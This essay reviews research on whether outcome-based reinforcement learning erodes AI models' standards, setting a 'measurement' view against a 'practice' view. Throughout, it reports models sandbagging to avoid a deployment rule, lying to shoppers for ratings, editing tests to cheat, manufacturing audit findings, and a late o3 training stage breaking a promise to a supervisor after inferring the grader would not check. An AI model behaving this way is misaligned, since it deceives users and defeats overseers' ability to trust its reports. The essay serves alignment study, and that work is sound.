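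In a follow-up with a newer version of the training, Barak and colleagues found that in most tests, models admitted misbehaviour more clearly after training. One exception was a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to avoid triggering a rule that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. In many cases, the model admitted that it had given wrong answers but not that the rule was the reason. The researchers regard most of these cases as borderline, but a developer would most want to know the motive.

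A confession also comes after the fact, so it reveals bad work without preventing it. It can only cover problems the model has detected. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't detected. A confession might therefore reveal that a model deliberately added £2 million to the bridge summary, but it wouldn't reveal a flaw in a proof that the model had wrongly judged valid.

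## Is the fault in outcome training as such, or in poorly chosen outcomes?

Suppose a shop pays its staff a commission on every sale, and they start telling customers that water-resistant jackets are waterproof. If the shop took back the commission on returned jackets, the false claims would probably become rarer, which suggests that the commission had rewarded the wrong outcome. But a salesperson who tells the truth only to keep the commission has no reason to be truthful about clearance stock, which customers can't return.

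People disagree about why outcome training erodes standards. On the measurement view, the reward measured the wrong thing, and a better-chosen outcome would fix the problem. On the practice view, following a standard is different from producing whatever satisfies a grader, even when both lead to the same output. The difference shows when the grader is absent or mistaken. MacIntyre's child who plays chess for candy, for example, may make only legal moves while the adult is watching but cheat when the adult looks away.

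### Judging advice by its consequences

The best evidence for the measurement view comes from an experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It used a simulated shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where training on satisfaction taught assistants to claim that products had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues argue that this happens because a shopper who rates advice immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction.

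Let $y$ be the assistant's reply, $a$ what the shopper then does, and $U(s,a)$ the benefit of doing $a$ if the facts are $s$. Ratings before and after the consequences correspond to

$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid y)}[U(s,a)], \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,a)],$$

where $b$ is the shopper's belief after reading the reply and $P$ is an estimate of the facts that doesn't depend on the reply. Suppose a microwave has no quick-start button, and buying it is worth 1 to the shopper if it has the button and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant falsely says "yes" and leaves the shopper 90% sure, $V_{\text{before}}$ is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ but $V_{\text{after}}$ is −1. If it truthfully says "no" and the shopper buys nothing, both are 0. The early rating rewards the lie and the later one rewards the truth.

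Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences of purchases, because exposing real people to bad ones would be costly and ethically doubtful. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper. It chose a product or none, was told whether the product had the requested feature, and then judged which of two assistants had served it better. The researchers trained Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b on 10,000 of these comparisons, and trained other copies on comparisons made before the shopper was told about the feature.

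Each shopper's true benefit is scored from −1 to 1. A product without the requested feature scores −1, and no purchase scores 0. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $400 when the cheapest suitable microwave costs $300 scores 0.75. With immediate feedback, Llama-2-7b earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, also on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true benefit was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating fell to 0.41 and the benefit rose to 0.18. Even when the much weaker Llama-2-7b simulated the consequences itself, the benefit was 0.12.

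Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8b on 200 people, who rated the assistant twice, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the consequences | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the consequences | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at first, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings couldn't have told which one was misleading its users.

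The improvement also carried over a little to other tasks. On a set of tests for invented facts, the original Llama-3-8b averaged 44%, the version trained on immediate feedback 43% and the hindsight version 50%. Another test asks a model to judge, yes or no, whether an answer contains invented facts. On its question-answering part, the three models scored 57%, 50% and 58% respectively. Guessing would score 50%, so hindsight feedback mostly avoided the drop seen with immediate feedback and did not make the model a good judge of truth.

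Hindsight is easy to use in a shop because the shopper soon finds out whether the microwave has the button. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on the error when the evaluator sees only the first $N$ steps of the consequences. If each step brings a benefit between 0 and 1 and counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the unseen steps can change the difference between two options by at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 9 when $N = 0$, about 3.1 when $N = 10$ and 0.05 when $N = 50$. Long hindsight therefore gives nearly the right comparison, provided the evaluator recognises the consequences. But a reader of the bridge summary may never discover that the £2 million was invented, however long the simulation runs.

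Changing the reward has helped in other settings too, as it did for the summaries that Cao and Xie scored by how well a solver could continue from them. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. The researchers first rewarded each investigation separately, either for how concerning its findings were or for identifying a behaviour they had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

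They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and half of the training used models with nothing to find. The auditor's audit quality score rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms. The measurement view explains this well, but the judge was now comparing the investigations themselves, so the improvement may have come from grading the work more closely rather than from choosing a better outcome.

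### Acting well instead of producing good results

Peli Grietzer makes a detailed case for the practice view in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026). He argues that rational people fit their actions to practices such as mathematics, friendship or art, rather than aiming them at final goals. A practice in his sense includes ways of acting, criteria for judging actions, and the resources people need to act, and good actions within it tend to lead to more good actions.

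Grietzer's main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics, in which the best work builds on earlier work and leads to further good work of many kinds. A mathematician who wants more good mathematics can therefore bring it about by doing good mathematics. Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". A scientist who promotes science scientifically, for example, would publish good research. The formula excludes propaganda, bribes and faked data, even though these might work for a while and might appeal to a scientist who cared only about how many people believed the truth.

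To make this precise, Grietzer proposes an agent that values the quality of its present action and, to a lesser extent, the quality of its later ones. For honesty, let $q(a)$ be how honest an action $a$ is and $Q$ the total honesty of the agent's later actions. The agent chooses the action with the highest

$$u(a) = f\big(q(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid a]\big),$$

where both $f$ and $g$ are bounded, and $g$ more tightly. Suppose $f$ ranges from 0 to 10 and $g$ from 0 to 3. A completely frank answer might get $9 + 1 = 10$, and a slightly less frank one that helps the agent stay honest later might get $8 + 2.5 = 10.5$. The agent prefers the less frank answer. But a lie that guarantees a perfectly honest future gets only $2 + 3 = 5$, and no future can make up for losing more than 3 points now. An agent that simply counted honest actions would tell the lie if it led to enough of them.

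This only works well if acting honestly is usually a good way to promote honesty. Otherwise the agent would often have to choose between the two, and would give up a lot of future honesty to act honestly now.

Grietzer also sketches how reinforcement learning might produce such an agent. A reward model, probably a language model, would rate the quality of each action, and the developer would limit the total reward for it. He gives four conditions for this to work. The quality must be natural enough that rewarding it in some situations makes it more common in new ones. Acting well must usually build the means to act well later, as when an actor's good performances in a regional theatre attract better directors. Training must always be able to improve the other abilities it rewards without losing the quality, as a kind engineering manager can become more effective without becoming ruthless.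 Finally, the developer must be able to build from the trained model a new reward model that human experts consider better than the old one, so that the process can be repeated.

The essay doesn't include an experiment, but earlier results are relevant to two of the conditions. DeepSeek's proof system came close to meeting the last condition, since the writer's new proofs gave the grader harder examples to learn from. Results from the chess models that Kim and colleagues trained show that the condition about other abilities isn't enough by itself. The models could improve their moves and analysis together, but did so only when the reward covered both.

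### Virtues as a target for training

Richard Ngo reaches a similar position in *Aligning to Virtues* by comparing the kinds of values a developer might give an AI. An AI that pursues particular consequences has an incentive to acquire power, one that follows fixed rules will sometimes be too rigid or too permissive, and one that obeys its users will help some of them harm others. Ngo would rather train AIs to have virtues such as integrity, kindness and honesty.

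The advantage of virtues over rules is easiest to see with honesty. An assistant that follows a rule against lying can still mislead a shopper with literally true statements, a practice called paltering, which Liang and colleagues studied. Someone with the virtue of honesty also tries to make sure the shopper understands correctly. Ngo adds that an honest agent is harder to talk into a white lie than one that weighs consequences each time, so a virtue might survive later attempts to train it away.

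Ngo acknowledges that virtues give an AI more room for judgment, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. One reader of the post asked to whom or what an AI should be dutiful. Another argued that people agree on the names of virtues but disagree widely about how to apply them, which is less of a problem for validity than for honour. A third thought reinforcement learning itself almost inherently corrodes virtue, because it damages any inclination to resist temptation. If that is right, a developer can't create virtues just by choosing a better reward, but nobody in the discussion offered experimental evidence for the claim.

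### Is a virtue just another thing to maximise?

One objection is that the practice view draws a distinction without a difference, because any policy can be described as maximising something. The formula for the ideal policy makes this easy to prove. For any policy $\pi$, set the reward to

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The ideal policy for this reward is $\pi$ itself, with $Z(x) = 1$. Both a perfectly honest assistant and one that sometimes lies therefore maximise some reward.

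Grietzer accepts this and says the difference lies in what the agent's utility depends on. A consequentialist agent in his sense cares about how the world turns out, and hardly at all about whether it performed a particular action. If two worlds have identical later events, an agent that promotes honesty honestly can still prefer the one it reached without lying. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that the practice view can't rest on the mathematics of maximisation. The view has to predict that some models behave differently from others in situations that training didn't cover.

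A second objection is that behaviour that looks virtuous may come from some other motive. An assistant may be honest because it has learned that graders like honesty. Ordinary tests can't reveal this, since such an assistant passes any test that rewards honesty.

A score for excellence is still a reward, and Grietzer's reward model can be wrong about what counts as excellent. The regress objection applies to it as much as to any other grader. If training on outcomes teaches a model to satisfy graders, training on scores for virtue could do the same.

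In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried this kind of training, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations from health, science and education. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that the models improved on several other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-20B for 100 training steps of 512 answers each. The model improved in subject areas it hadn't trained on and was less likely to misbehave when asked to play a bad character. Two other models improved much less, perhaps because the training data was too weak for them or because they had less room to improve.

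In at least some models, rewarding a trait can make it more common well outside the training tasks. This supports the view that the fault lies in poorly chosen outcomes, because it suggests that an ordinary reward can teach something like a virtue. But it also helps the view that outcome training itself is at fault, because the tests can't show whether the model would still be truthful if it believed that its grader preferred a lie.

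### Equal rewards, different behaviour

The measurement view has a related problem. Suppose one summariser checks every claim against the article, and another checks them only when it expects someone to grade the summary. If a perfect grader scores every training example, both get full marks. A more accurate reward can't separate them because neither makes a mistake during training, and the difference appears only afterwards.

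*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports on four controlled environments in which models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only when a situation looked like a test or claiming too readily that their answers were correct. Sometimes a model's ordinary score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts spread during further training or became harder to remove.

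These environments had flaws that the models could exploit, so a defender of the measurement view can reply that a better reward would have prevented the shortcuts. To test the practice view directly, researchers have to change only what a model believes about its grader.

### Do models side with their grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured how much a model sides with a grader when someone else wants something different. They trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that describe what each party prefers. In one version, OpenAI's grader prefers one way of writing lists in Python and users prefer another. In a second version, the preferences are reversed. If a model uses the first way 90% of the time after training on the first version and 60% after training on the second, the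 30-percentage-point difference measures how much it sides with the grader over the users.

The documents need to describe two conflicting preferences. In early experiments with only one preference, models often guessed that everyone else shared it, so a model that wanted to please users would also adopt the grader's preference.

The researchers first checked the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target every time. On three longer or more complicated tests, the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly, perhaps because its training had worked less well.

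They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against users, leadership and even a fictional European law. Behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the later models probably hadn't just become better at absorbing the documents.

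The results for honesty are more striking. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
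| Late | 87% | 9% |

Belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. In one example the researchers selected, the late model recalled that leadership considered broken promises a serious failure, inferred that the grader would probably only run the tests, promised not to use the tool, and then used it. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

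The practice view predicts this kind of result. The late model could be very honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early model did, so a developer who tested it with such a grader would have concluded that training had made it better.

However, the experiment doesn't show what caused the change. If the graders in o3's training made mistakes, a model could get more reward by learning what they accepted than by doing each task properly, and the measurement view would also explain the result. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. After this training, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b and from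 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. A badly flawed reward therefore made both models much more responsive to their grader, as one would expect on the measurement view.

The evidence on o3 also comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The two runs differ in too many ways to show why their results do. But outcome training evidently doesn't always make a model side with its grader, at least not enough for this method to detect.

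### Which traits does training spread?

Whether a model learns to satisfy its grader or to do the task depends on how much reward each habit earns and how often the model practises it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to predict this before reinforcement learning begins, by combining how often the model already shows a behaviour with how much more reward than average that behaviour earns. A related equation predicts how fast reward will rise from how much it varies between attempts. With one constant fitted on a single run, the equation's predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The method also accurately predicted how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour, which supports the view that the fault lies in poorly chosen outcomes.

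Soubki and colleagues ran a small simulation in which the reward depended only on an action's quality, and they varied how strongly quality correlated with another trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. A developer therefore has to consider everything that correlates with a high reward, including traits the reward doesn't measure.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research develop this into a general method called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The method predicts that, with computation held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking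 reward.

Suppose a developer has enough computation for 1,000 updates. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets about 100 updates, and with 100 environments it gets about 10. The strategy of working out what the grader rewards can get all 1,000 in both cases. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can similarly win even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough.

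The usual way to fix a shortcut is to add training environments where it fails, such as game levels with the coin somewhere other than the far right. This teaches the agent to stop always running to the right, but it might also teach a more capable model to take its grader into account.

Training on varied tasks doesn't by itself favour guessing what the grader will accept, because doing each task properly also works across all of them. Which strategy earns more reward depends on how often the grader disagrees with the task's own standards. Suppose graders accept properly done work on 95% of tasks, while a model that guesses what they will accept succeeds on 97%, so guessing earns more. If the developer improves the graders until they accept 99% of properly done work, and the model still guesses wrong on 3% of tasks, doing the work properly earns more. Better outcomes can therefore remove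 the advantage of guessing. If both strategies succeed equally often, the reward doesn't favour either.

### Does it matter how developers describe the training?

If only the reward mattered, two models that earned it in the same way should behave alike afterwards. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested a similar prediction in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways the reward had never encouraged, including sabotaging code.

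They then changed the instructions so that cheating counted as acceptable during training, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved much less elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the method works by reducing the conflict between what the developer seems to want and what the grader rewards. They consider it only a partial solution, citing research by Dubiński and colleagues in which models trained this way could still generalise badly.

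The measurement view can explain why the problem arose, since a reward that caught the cheating would have prevented it. It is less able to explain the effect of the instructions, which didn't make the reward more accurate. The practice view explains that effect better. If an adult tells a child that moving twice is allowed in today's game, the child who does it isn't cheating and learns nothing about cheating at other games. Similarly, a model may learn "do what this task allows" from one set of instructions and "break the rules when that earns more reward" from another, although the graded behaviour is the same.

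This shows that choosing the right outcome is only part of choosing what a model learns. The instructions are part of the input $x$, so training on different instructions means training on different data, and neural networks often generalise differently from different data. A difference in generalisation therefore doesn't show that the model has acquired a virtue or a vice.

### What would count against each view?

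The measurement view would be seriously weakened if models trained with accurate graders still learned to follow the grader instead of the standard. The arithmetic models of Soubki and colleagues come close to this, since some of them learned to copy wrong suggestions even though their grader was always correct. A defender could answer that the training problems were badly chosen, because copying worked too often on them. That's a fair answer, but it extends the view from the outcome to the whole training setup. If defenders could blame every failure on the setup after the fact, no result would count against the view.

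The practice view would be hard to defend if models trained only on good outcomes kept to the standard even when they believed that the grader rewarded something else or that nobody would check. The hindsight-trained assistants' slight improvement on other tests and the result for Olmo 3 both suggest that this could happen. Neither is conclusive, because the assistants had no reason to think that those tests rewarded falsehoods, and Olmo may not have had enough of the right kind of training to learn to follow its grader.

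Researchers could test both predictions in the simulated shop by training one copy of a model on immediate ratings and another copy on hindsight ratings. They would then use invented documents to convince each copy either that shoppers always find out what they have bought or that they never do, as when a gift goes straight to someone else. If the hindsight-trained assistant told the truth equally often in both cases, the better outcome would have taught it to be honest with shoppers in general. If it started inventing quick-start buttons once it believed that nobody would find out, it would have learned only to avoid complaints.
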